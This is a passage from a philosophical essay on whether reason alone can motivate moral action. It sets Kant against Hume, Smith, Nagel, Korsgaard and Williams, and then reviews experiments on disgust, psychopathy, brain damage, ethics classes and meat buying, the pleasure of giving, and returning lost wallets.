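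Kant's better response is to repeat his reply to Garve that people deserve happiness only if they have acted from duty, so someone who acts for the reward does not deserve it. This reply is limited in the same way as before, since a person can be mistaken about whether he deserves happiness.

Schopenhauer could find better support in the second *Critique*, where Kant says that if the highest good were impossible, the law that commands us to promote it would be directed to "vain imaginary ends" and would therefore be false. This seems to make the trustee's duty depend on whether virtue can ever bring happiness. Kant can answer that a command needs an achievable end, but the end need not include a reward for the person who obeys. A general cannot order his troops to take a city that does not exist, but they can take a real one without fighting for plunder. This answer works for a command to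 promote the highest good, but it does not explain why the duty to return a deposit should depend on the highest good at all. The maxim of keeping the money fails the universal-law test whether or not anyone is ever happy in proportion to his virtue.

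## Whether reason can move anyone without a prior desire

Even if egoism is false, every good deed may still depend on a desire. The trustee may return the money because he wants to be honest, or because he wants the heirs to have what is theirs, with no thought of his own contentment. Hume could agree that such a man acts unselfishly and still deny that reason alone moves him. Kant therefore has to show that recognizing a duty can move someone even when doing it would satisfy no desire he already had.

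### Hume's argument

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, that reason alone never moves anyone. He concludes from this, in the later section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, that moral distinctions do not come from reason.

1. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or works out what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas affects what we do only by helping us to work out causes. A merchant adds up an account to find out what sum will settle it.
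3. Working out causes affects what we do only if we already care about the cause or the effect.
4. Reason alone therefore never moves anyone.
5. Morality does move people. They do some things because they think them obligatory and avoid others because they think them unjust.
6. Something that moves people cannot rest entirely on something that does not.
7. Morality therefore does not come from reason alone.

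Hume adds that reason cannot even hold a passion back, since only an opposing impulse could do that. When someone seems to master a passion by reason, Hume thinks a calm desire has overcome a violent one. Calm desires such as benevolence and the love of life often disturb the mind so little that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel, and we mistake them for reason. Kant says people make the opposite mistake about the same experience, taking the work of reason for a feeling. A trustee who calmly takes the money out of the drawer therefore cannot tell by introspection whether reason or a calm desire moved him.

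Hume supports the second step with examples from mathematics and with the general claim that demonstration concerns ideas, whereas the will concerns realities. Both are open to doubt. Kant's universal-law test also compares ideas, since the trustee compares his maxim with the same maxim as a law for everyone, but the test produces a verdict about what to do. Hume's examples show that sums move nobody, which is poor evidence that such a verdict would move nobody. A verdict about whether to hand over money also concerns realities as well as ideas.

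Hume has another argument that does not depend on this step. He says that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false, and that reason can oppose only what is false. His anger, he says, no more refers to anything beyond himself than his being thirsty or "more than five foot high" does. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Anger is a bad example, because people are angry at someone about something. The argument also assumes that a will can conflict with reason only by being false. Kant objects that the man who keeps the deposit cannot will his maxim and also will that it be a universal law. Two acts of will can conflict in this way without either being false.

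"Morality does move people" can also mean either that moral judgments move people by themselves or that they do so with the help of a separate desire. The belief that a cup contains poison moves people to put it down only because they want to live, but that doesn't show that the belief does not come from reason. Hume's conclusion that morality does not come from reason therefore requires that moral judgments move people without a separate desire. His evidence, that people often act on their opinions about duty, does not show this.

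### Direction of fit

Modern Humeans put the point in terms of belief and desire. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law calls their view "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind. It owes much to Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example of a detective who follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket does not match his list, he should change what is in the basket, but if it does not match the detective's record, the detective should change the record. A belief is like the record because it should fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the person tries to make the world fit it.

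In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Michael Smith (1987) distinguishes belief from desire by how they behave rather than by the metaphor. If someone believes that the money is in the drawer and then sees that the drawer is empty, his belief tends to disappear. But if he wants the heirs to have the money and sees that they don't, his desire tends to persist and disposes him to take it to them. Smith then argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire, because acting for a reason involves having a goal, having a goal means being in a state the world has to fit, and such a state is a desire.

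In the same year, Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had missed the central issue and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour. Smith's argument is compatible with Kant's view. The trustee has a desire, by Kant's own definition, when he sets out for the heirs' house, but the argument does not establish where that desire came from. Kant thinks it came from recognizing a duty.

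Humeans usually add that a person could have any given belief without any given desire. A depressed person, for example, may still believe that he ought to help his friends but have lost all desire to do so. This shows that the belief does not guarantee the desire, but the belief could still sometimes produce it, since a cause may have its effect on one occasion and fail on another.

### Judgment as an attitude

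Smith later built a book, *The Moral Problem* (1994), around three claims that are each plausible but hard to hold together.

1. To judge an action wrong is to have a belief about it.
2. Anyone who judges an action wrong has some motive not to do it, without the help of a separate desire.
3. A belief alone never gives anyone a motive.

Sentimentalists can adopt non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are not beliefs. Simon Blackburn holds that someone who calls an action wrong expresses disapproval, and Allan Gibbard holds that the speaker expresses acceptance of norms for feeling guilt and anger. An attitude of this kind already inclines a person to act, so Blackburn and Gibbard need no further desire to explain why moral judgments move people. Michael Smith (2009) discusses this inference in *The motivation argument for non-cognitivism*.

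Blackburn and Gibbard have a harder time explaining reasoning about right and wrong. A trustee may accept that if keeping the money is wrong, then paying his brother to keep it is wrong too, before he has decided whether keeping it is wrong. He does not yet disapprove of either action, but "wrong" must mean the same here as when he later condemns keeping the money, or he could not conclude that paying his brother to keep it is wrong. Both philosophers have given detailed replies, but the problem does not arise for someone who thinks moral judgments are beliefs.

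Jesse Prinz and Michael Slote stay closer to Hutcheson and Hume. For Prinz, to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment towards it, a standing disposition to feel emotions such as guilt or anger, but he allows that moral judgments can be true relative to the sentiments of the person making them. Slote explains approval by empathy. A spectator feels warmth when he sees someone act warmly towards others and a chill when he sees someone act coldly. Slote thinks that nobody without empathy could fully understand moral words, and that the same empathy gives people some motive to help. It is less obvious how warmth is involved in returning money to rich heirs who will waste it.

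### The amoralist

An amoralist judges an action wrong but does not care. Suppose a trustee agrees that he has no right to the money, follows every argument for returning it, corrects other people's mistakes about those arguments, and keeps the money without any reluctance. Internalists about motivation think that his judgment, if sincere, must give him some motive to return the money, though a stronger motive may prevail. Externalists think that he also needs a separate desire, such as the wish to be moral, which most people happen to have. If the amoralist is possible, the externalists are right, and Hume's premise that moral judgments move people by themselves is false.

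Some internalists reply that the amoralist does not really judge the action wrong, but means only that other people call it wrong, as an atheist may say that a relic is holy. This describes someone who merely reports local opinion, but not a trustee who disagrees with his neighbours about hard cases and gives good arguments for his own view.

Michael Smith makes a weaker claim, that someone who judges an action right either has a motive to do it or is practically irrational. On this view the amoralist can exist, but his reason is defective as well as his character. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith's defence of this claim fails. The claim needs a defence because a Humean will call the amoralist cold or dishonest but see no error in his thinking. Studies of psychopathy and brain injury bear on whether such people exist, but not on whether they are irrational.

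Smith also attacks the externalists' explanation of why good people's motives change with their moral judgments. Suppose a good woman means to vote for a libertarian party until a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the social democrats, and her motives change accordingly. Externalists seem to need a standing desire to explain this change, and the obvious one is a desire to do whatever is right. But Smith says good people care directly about honesty, their friends and their children. He argues that someone who cared about these only because it was right to do so would have a fetish about morality.

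An externalist can reply that people may care both about doing what is right and directly about other people. A father usually gets up at night because his child is crying. On the tenth night he may get up only because he ought to, and few people would call that a fetish. Someone who does not yet know whether to report a colleague's fraud can hardly be guided by a desire to report it, but her wish to do whatever is right can guide her. Once she has decided, she may also begin to care directly about the people the fraud harmed.

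Smith's charge of fetishism would also apply to Kant's grieving philanthropist, who helps simply because he ought to. Anyone who admires the philanthropist has a reason to reject the charge, whether or not reason alone moves him to help.

### Desires that reasons produce

Kant's followers keep the internalist claim but hold that belief alone can give someone a motive. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguishes desires that come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by deliberation. He grants that people who pursue a goal on purpose can be said to want it. But he argues that whatever explains why they pursue the goal also explains why they want it, and that this explanation need not include another desire.

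In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden traces the influence of this passage on Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. Foot's example is a man who is not hungry now but goes shopping because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. On Nagel's account, the thought of tomorrow moves him, and we say that he wants to avoid hunger only because that thought moved him. His desire is a logically necessary condition of his action but need not be one of its causes. Similarly, the trustee could want to pay the heirs only in the sense that recognizing the debt moved him to pay it.

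Pigden objects that something can follow logically from a description and still be a cause. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, yet his parents helped bring him into existence. Similarly, even if "he shopped in order not to be hungry" entails that the man wanted not to be hungry, the desire may still have caused him to go to the shop.

Pigden considers whether Nagel meant only that our concepts do not rule out action without a prior desire. Pigden accepts that claim, but it does not show that people can act this way. Nothing in the concept of a pig rules out flying, yet pigs don't fly. Nagel wanted to show that selfish people make a mistake, which requires that people can in fact act on reasons without a prior desire.

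The objection defeats Nagel's inference, but it does not show that the shopper already desired his future comfort or that foresight would not have moved him without that desire. Nagel's explanation remains possible, and the Humeans still have to support their generalization that people are never moved without a prior desire.

Another way to resist Hume is to accept that every motive involves a desire but deny that desires are beyond the reach of reason. According to *Desire, Judgment, and Reason*, Nagel described this option but did not take it, and Warren Quinn, Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon are among those who reject his reason for avoiding it. Scanlon thinks that wanting something is largely having one's attention drawn to considerations that seem to count in its favour. On his view, a rational person who judges that he has conclusive reason to do something normally intends to do it and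 needs no further motivation.

Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees. He does not want music or news and sees nothing good in having a radio on. On Smith's definition he has a desire, because he is disposed to change the world in a certain way, but this desire seems to give him no reason to turn the radios on. Humeans can answer that the disposition still explains what he does. The example supports the claim that a bare urge does not justify an action better than it supports the claim that something other than an urge must cause the action.

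### Whether doubt about motivation stands alone

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reason by itself can tell us what to do, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason by itself can move us to do it. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism.

Korsgaard accepts that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only so far as they are rational. Rage, grief or illness can prevent someone from acting on a reason he recognizes. This happens with ordinary means and ends too. A man with toothache may want relief, know that the dentist would provide it, and never make an appointment. Hume has to say that the man does not really want relief or that he wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may be irrational. If so, a consideration can leave someone unmoved and still give him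 a reason. If there are principles of pure practical reason, rational people can act on them, so a sceptic has to show that there are none.

This is a good reply to Hume's argument in the *Treatise*. Hume lists what reasoning can do and infers from the list that reason cannot move anyone. Someone who thinks the universal-law test belongs on the list can reject that inference.

Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that Korsgaard never explains how pure reason could move a body. She compares being moved by a reason to accepting the conclusion of a sound argument, which needs no special psychological mechanism, but accepting a conclusion doesn't involve moving the body. Russell imagines someone who claims that there are cold flames, which set things alight without heat. When asked how, he replies that flames must ignite flammable things, and that anything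 they fail to ignite was damp or not flammable. This accounts for the cases where the flames fail but doesn't explain how they ever ignite anything. Russell adds that a sceptic can reverse Korsgaard's argument. If reasons must be able to motivate, and nobody can say how pure reason does so, perhaps there are no reasons of pure reason.

Russell is right that Korsgaard offers no mechanism, and Kant admitted that he could not explain one either. But Humeans explain less than the comparison with heat suggests. If a desire is by definition a state that disposes a person to act, saying that a desire moved the trustee is a little like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. To explain more, a Humean would have to describe how desires work in the brain, and a Kantian could hope for a similar description of how recognizing a duty works there.

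In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) argues against Kant by comparing acting from duty with taking the means to one's ends. Kant thought that the advice to exercise for one's health gets its force from the desire to be healthy, and that only duty needs a special explanation. Korsgaard replies that wanting health may make someone want to exercise, but only deciding to pursue it commits him to exercising. If he had a duty to stay healthy, he would have the same reason to exercise even without desiring health. In her view, action by its nature involves taking the means to one's ends, which makes it effective, and following laws one gives oneself, which makes it one's own. So duty poses no special problem, though we can doubt whether reason moves us at all.

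She replies that this wider doubt cannot help anyone decide what to do. If a device in your brain controlled your thoughts, you might decide to spend the morning working, suspect that the device caused that decision, and go shopping in rebellion. But the device might have caused that too. To do anything, you have to ignore the device and choose as if you were free.

The example of the man with toothache supports part of this. Giving him another desire, to take the means to his ends, would not help, because he would have to act on that desire as well. People therefore need some disposition to take the means that is not another desire. Humeans can grant this and say that the disposition only transfers motivation from an end to its means, whereas Kant needs the law to produce motivation itself. The example of the device shows that we must deliberate as if reason could move us, but this is compatible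 with reason never doing so. Korsgaard accepts that we cannot know theoretically that we are free. She says that Kant still had to prove that the laws we should give ourselves are laws for everyone.

### Reasons and existing motives

A Humean may concede that people can sometimes reason their way to new motives, but still ask what they reason from. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with motives he already has. This view is also called internalism, but it concerns what reasons people have, not whether moral judgments motivate them.

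Williams counts loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and dispositions to value things among a person's existing motives, and none of these need be selfish. On his view, a desire based on a false belief gives no reason to act, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. Deliberation includes imagining what something would be like, and it can create or destroy desires. A trustee who imagines telling his children where the money came from may find that he has a reason to return it.

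In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose his family say that he has a reason to enlist, whatever he cares about. Williams calls this an external reason and argues against it.

1. If something is a reason for acting, a person could act on it, and it would then help to explain what he did.
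2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he does intentionally.
3. An external reason is supposed to exist whether or not Owen has any motive to enlist. It could therefore explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and so gained a motive.
4. He would have to gain this motive by deliberating correctly. If his family's stirring speeches carried him away, that would not show that he had a reason all along.
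5. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead from them to enlisting, his reason would be internal after all.
6. There is therefore no way for an external reason statement to be true.

Williams allows that Owen's family can call him selfish or say that things would be better if he enlisted. But Williams thinks they are bluffing if they call Owen irrational while admitting that nothing he cares about supports enlisting. A Humean can say the same of anyone who calls the amoralist trustee irrational.

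Korsgaard replied in her 1986 article that every rational being's motives may include a capacity to act on principles of pure reason. Every trustee would then have an internal reason to return the money, even if he sometimes failed to act on it. Williams's argument, as it stands, does not exclude this. He considers the suggestion that rational people are generally disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, and answers that it only postpones the question of what they believe. Owen's family have nothing to add here, but Kant can say that the trustee believes his maxim could not be a universal law. Hume and Kant still disagree about whether this belief could move a man who cared about nothing connected with it.

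Interpreters of Williams disagree about his aims. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* suggests that philosophers have widely misunderstood his argument. In *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025), Matthieu Queloz argues that internalism about reasons is the philosophical basis of Williams's liberalism, and connects it with his later interest in imaginatively entering another outlook without endorsing it. If Queloz is right, the dispute over whether Owen has a reason to enlist is about more than logic, because his family, in telling him that he has one, would be refusing to understand him on his own terms. But someone who fully understands a dishonest trustee's outlook can still wonder whether reasoning could lead him to abandon it.

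### What counts as a desire

Some of this disagreement disappears once both sides define "desire". If a desire is any state that disposes a person to change the world, everyone can agree that the trustee had one when he took the money to the heirs. Hume's claim is then true but consistent with Kant's view. The two conflict only if the desire must exist before the trustee recognizes his duty and independently of it.

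On this reading, the claim is partly about psychology. Pigden thinks a desire is more than an impulse towards one action. A man who wants the heirs to have their money will take the ferry if the bridge is down. So if a trustee's new honesty came from an old desire, there should be earlier signs of that desire. Suppose he showed no concern for other people's property until he thought through the universal-law test, and has paid his debts ever since. That would be evidence for Kant, though a Humean could look for some other desire, such as a dislike of inconsistency.

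No such case could establish Kant's view that the law moves every rational being. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars who likes the taste of human brains. She knows that it is wrong to eat them and does not care. Two philosophers could agree about everything she believes, wants and does, yet disagree about whether she is irrational. Their disagreement would be about the concept of rationality. Pigden complains that some of Nagel's admirers settle the matter by definition, counting nobody as rational unless moral considerations can move him.

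To do better, a Kantian has to find a mistake in the mantis's reasoning, and the universal-law test reveals one only if she cannot will her maxim as a law. On Korsgaard's practical reading, a mantis who wants to keep her own brain would fail the test if she could lose it in a world where everyone ate brains, but a mantis whose shell nobody could break would pass.

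## What experiments show about emotion, reasoning and moral conduct

Experiments can test claims that both sides make about human beings, though they cannot settle whether the mantis is irrational. If moral judgments consist in feelings, changing people's feelings should change their judgments, and people who feel little should judge differently from others. If reasoning can move people, a good argument should sometimes change what they do. Psychologists have tested these predictions, along with the egoist's claim that people do good for the pleasure of it.

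### Disgust and harsher judgments

Researchers have used disgust more than any other emotion because a bad smell can cause it, whereas anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained the word, and judged the same conduct more harshly when the word appeared. Later researchers caused disgust by spraying a foul smell, seating people at a filthy desk, or showing them a film scene in which a drug addict searches a disgusting toilet.

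Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. They measured the effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' average judgments divided by the typical spread of judgments within a group. A *d* of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Disgust made judgments harsher by a *d* of only 0.11, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, so journals had probably favoured positive results. When they corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01.

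They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit on the effect of disgust, because someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and the annoyance rather than the disgust may make him judge more harshly. But they found a larger effect for disgusting tastes and smells. They also found a small effect (0.21) on judgments of innocent actions, though it rests on only 13 experiments and was not reliable in the unpublished ones.

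Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked people to judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those using ice water judged most severely, so general discomfort may matter more than disgust. In a second experiment, the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against bodily or sexual purity than for other offences.

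People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of .23 across studies with 72,443 participants. The correlation does not show that disgust causes the judgments, since strict people may notice more things that disgust them. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was more strongly connected to judgments of immorality than disgust was. Participants also found it disgusting when a nurse changed an elderly patient's soiled sheets, though this is a good thing to do.

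These results count against the view Haidt popularized in 2001, that quick feelings cause most moral judgments. They do not count against Hume, because a smell in the room is not evidence of anyone's character. Even if foul smells had made people much harsher, Hume could have treated the effect as a distortion to correct, as people correct for distance.

A fairer test would look at the feelings that the action itself arouses. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment by Edward Royzman and colleagues (2011), who gave people dilemmas where someone had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. If the stronger feeling decides, people who felt more disgust than sympathy should have rejected the incest. But people's beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the relative strength of the two feelings. A sentimentalist can answer that without some feeling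 for the victims, nobody would care which choice did less harm.

### People who feel less

People with psychopathy feel little guilt, remorse or empathy, and many of them lie, cheat and hurt others, so they are the obvious candidates for real amoralists. In 1995 James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals could distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three say talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but hitting is not acceptable even with permission. Blair's psychopaths did not draw this distinction reliably. Surprisingly, they tended to say that every act they were asked about was wrong, even if it was allowed.

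Blair thought that people who do not respond to others' distress cannot see what makes hitting different from talking. But patients hoping for release had a reason to condemn everything. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive by telling 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed actions were moral violations, so that condemning all of them would not help. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the actions, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is wrong.

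Their method solves one problem but creates another, because a prisoner who knows how many actions he has to pick out can succeed by guessing what most people would say. He may then be reporting other people's morality without making a moral judgment himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own moral judgments from their understanding of society's standards by asking some people whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. People with more psychopathic traits seemed to differ in both.

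Other studies conflict. The title of *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes the amoralist's pattern, but the paper's survey of earlier work lists some studies in which psychopathy affected decisions about moral dilemmas and others in which it did not. *Rational, emotional, or both?* may explain this conflict, since it found that different components of psychopathy are associated with opposite decisions. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers another explanation, which is that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and people can apply these without responding to anyone's distress.

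If psychopaths do judge normally, this is only weak evidence against Slote's view that nobody without empathy fully understands moral words, since psychopaths may have some empathy, though less than other people. Their crimes also do not show that their judgments fail to move them at all, since someone may be reluctant to rob a shop but want the money more. Joshua May, a philosopher who defends rationalism, adds in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that psychopaths also have trouble with attention, planning and learning from punishment. If so, we cannot attribute their bad conduct to a lack of feeling alone.

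A second kind of evidence comes from people with brain damage. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for emotion, with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The six patients judged most cases as the others did, but they more often approved of directly harming one person when this was necessary to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find a group of villagers.

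A review of such work, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, finds the same pattern in later studies and adds that these patients tend to judge attempted and accidental harm by the outcome and give less weight to intention. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, an area important for memory. These patients rejected harming one person to save others more often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

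Emotion therefore seems to affect what people say about these extreme cases, but it is less clear how. *Cold or calculating?* examines whether people who would sacrifice one person to save five reason more carefully than others or feel less aversion to harming someone. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* supports the second explanation for patients with frontal damage. This is awkward for some of Kant's followers, because the refusal to sacrifice an innocent person may come from an emotional aversion even though it sounds like respect for a moral law. But even if a person refuses out of horror, the universal-law test may still show that he was right to refuse.

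Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with this damage are real amoralists, because they can say what is right but lack the usual bodily responses and often behave badly. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the patients mostly answer questions about hypothetical cases. There is little evidence that patients who have to act judge that they themselves ought to do something but feel no motive to do it. A better test would record a patient's judgment and conduct in the same situation, which is difficult to arrange.

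### Whether argument changes conduct

Researchers who want to show that argument can change conduct need a decision that people make often and that leaves a record. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), used students' lunch purchases. They divided 1,332 philosophy students in California into discussion groups, some on eating meat and others on giving to charity. The meat groups read an article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering that factory farming causes. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could also watch a short film about factory farms.

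From their teaching experience, two of the researchers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, expected the students to buy less meat. Another, Eric Schwitzgebel, expected no measurable change, because he and Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors in matters such as answering students' emails, giving to charity and returning library books.

Cokelet and Singer were right. The researchers had 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Only one student seems to have become a vegetarian, so most of the change came from many students buying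 a little less meat.

Other parts of the study were less encouraging. The researchers gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10% in each group used them for a vegetarian meal, though too few students used the vouchers at all for this to be a good test. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were less inclined to avoid such spending than students who had not read it. And students who thought eating meat unethical bought only slightly less of it than those who did not (a correlation of −.13). An internalist can say that the judgment gave them a motive that was often too weak, but the result is little evidence that moral judgment strongly affects what people eat.

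The students might also have responded to the film, or to their teaching assistants, who in the meat groups were all vegetarians. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 730 students, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). Only half of the discussion groups saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat.

| Group | Purchases with meat before | Purchases with meat after |
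|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |
| Article and discussion only | 30% | 25% |
| Students not in these classes | 31% | 30% |

The film did not affect students' opinions. Overall, the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film may have affected purchases, but the study had receipts for only 113 of the students, and the decline in purchases without the film was barely statistically significant. The effect was about the same whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

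More recent work is mixed. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025) gave café vouchers to people who had watched a video about either the environmental cost of meat or renewable energy. Of those who had watched the video about meat, 73% chose a meal without meat, compared with 29% of the others, but there were only 39 people in the two groups combined. In a second study with 102 students, about 20% of those who had seen a video about meat chose a vegan dinner, compared with none of the others.

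Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* summarizes a wider review that describes meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products as an "unsolved problem". Interventions aimed only at red or processed meat had an average effect of 0.25, more than three times the average for those aimed at all animal products. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticizes the review for leaving out small studies and guessing at many effect sizes. Even so, the review is a reason not to expect every class to do as well as those in California.

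The Californian studies are good evidence that teaching people an argument can change what they do, and they count against the view that people use moral reasoning only to excuse what they would have done anyway. But Hutcheson could easily accept them. Rachels appeals to animal suffering, and students who already disliked suffering may have learned that what they ate caused it, just as a compassionate person may change his mind about a punishment after learning its effects. To test Kant's view, researchers would need an argument that appealed to nothing the students already cared about, and they could hardly list everything a student cares about.

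### The pleasure of helping

In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while some of the money went to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others were voluntary. Brain areas that respond to rewards became more active even when the transfer was compulsory, and more active still when it was voluntary. NIH (2007) reports that participants whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave nearly twice as often as the others.

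A woman whose money goes to the food bank in a compulsory transfer has done nothing to be proud of, so her response suggests that she is glad the food bank has the money. This fits Hutcheson's view that people enjoy other people's good for its own sake. The stronger response to voluntary gifts suggests that people also enjoy being the one who gives, which economists call a "warm glow". Neither result shows that the women gave for the sake of this pleasure. A person who cares about hungry people will be pleased when they get food, and we would expect her to give more often too.

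Behavioural studies have also found that giving makes people happier, but the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Lara Aknin and colleagues repeated the main experiments with larger samples in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020). Among 712 students, those who bought something for a stranger in need were happier afterwards than those who bought something for themselves. A second experiment found no such difference among 1,950 adults who only remembered spending money on somebody else or on themselves. A third, with 5,199 people and a more engaging version of the memory task, found a small difference. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* reports a repeat of an influential 2008 experiment, with 133 people instead of 46. The original analysis showed no significant difference in the new data, but a more direct measure of happiness did.

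The pleasure of giving appears early in life. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, filmed 134 children between 16 and 24 months old as they gave crackers to a puppet monkey. People who did not know the purpose of the study rated the children's faces from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average was 5.07 when children gave the monkey one of their own crackers, 4.32 when they received crackers, and 4.21 when the experimenter asked them to give a cracker to themselves. The last figure is evidence against a possible explanation of earlier results, that children simply enjoyed doing what an adult asked.

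The children were nearly as happy (4.94) when they watched the experimenter feed the monkey, so most of their pleasure seems to have come from seeing the monkey get a cracker. Giving away their own crackers pleased them no more than giving away the experimenter's, so there is no sign that they enjoyed making a sacrifice. A child of eighteen months presumably doesn't consider whether her maxim could be a universal law, and her pleasure is what sentimentalists would expect to find before any grasp of duty. Kant could accept this, since he never denied that people enjoy sympathy, but he would not call that enjoyment moral pleasure.

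Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people help for the sake of a reward. In a 1981 experiment, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. The researchers told some students that Elaine was very like them, to increase their sympathy. They let some students leave early, while others would have to keep watching. Among students with less sympathy, 64% offered to help if they would have to keep watching, but only 18% if they could leave. These students apparently wanted to end their own discomfort. Among those with more sympathy, 91% offered to help even though they could leave.

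People who help others may do so for the pleasure of having helped. In a 1988 study, Batson's group told students that they might be able to save someone from shocks, then told some of them that the danger had passed without their doing anything. Students who wanted the pleasure of having helped should have been disappointed, but those who felt sympathy were about as pleased as when they had prevented the shocks themselves. An egoist can reply that they wanted the pleasure of seeing the person safe, whoever was responsible. Batson tested this in 1991 by offering people further news of someone in need. If the egoist were right, those who felt sympathy should have been more eager to hear the news when it was more likely to be good, but their eagerness did not rise steadily with the chance of good news.

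Batson's results support Hutcheson and Butler against the egoist, although an egoist can always suggest another reward as the motive. They support Kant less, because he objects to acting from sympathy even when it is unselfish.

### Returning what belongs to someone else

Hardly any of these experiments concern honesty about property. *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019) comes closest to the case of the deposit. Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand more than 17,000 apparently lost wallets to employees at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. The employees could easily have kept the wallets, which were transparent cases containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address.

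On average, employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money and 51% of the time if it held about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried about $94, and the contact rate rose to 72%. Both economists and the general public had expected larger sums to make people less honest. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people care about the owner and also dislike thinking of themselves as thieves, and that keeping a larger sum makes it harder to avoid seeing themselves that way.

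This counts against the crude egoist view that people return money only when they might be caught. But it is compatible with most accounts of the trustee. An employee may have sympathized with the owner, wanted to keep a good opinion of himself, or simply recognized that the money wasn't his. Each motive would have given him a stronger reason to write when the wallet held more money.

### May's reading and the sentimentalist reading

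May thinks the evidence as a whole supports rationalism. He argues that moral judgment consists mainly of inference, much of it fast and unconscious, about matters such as who caused a harm and whether it was intentional. Feelings can draw attention to these matters but otherwise have little influence on judgment, which is why incidental disgust hardly changes people's verdicts. He also argues that people's beliefs about what they ought to do can produce new desires without any earlier desire to be moral.

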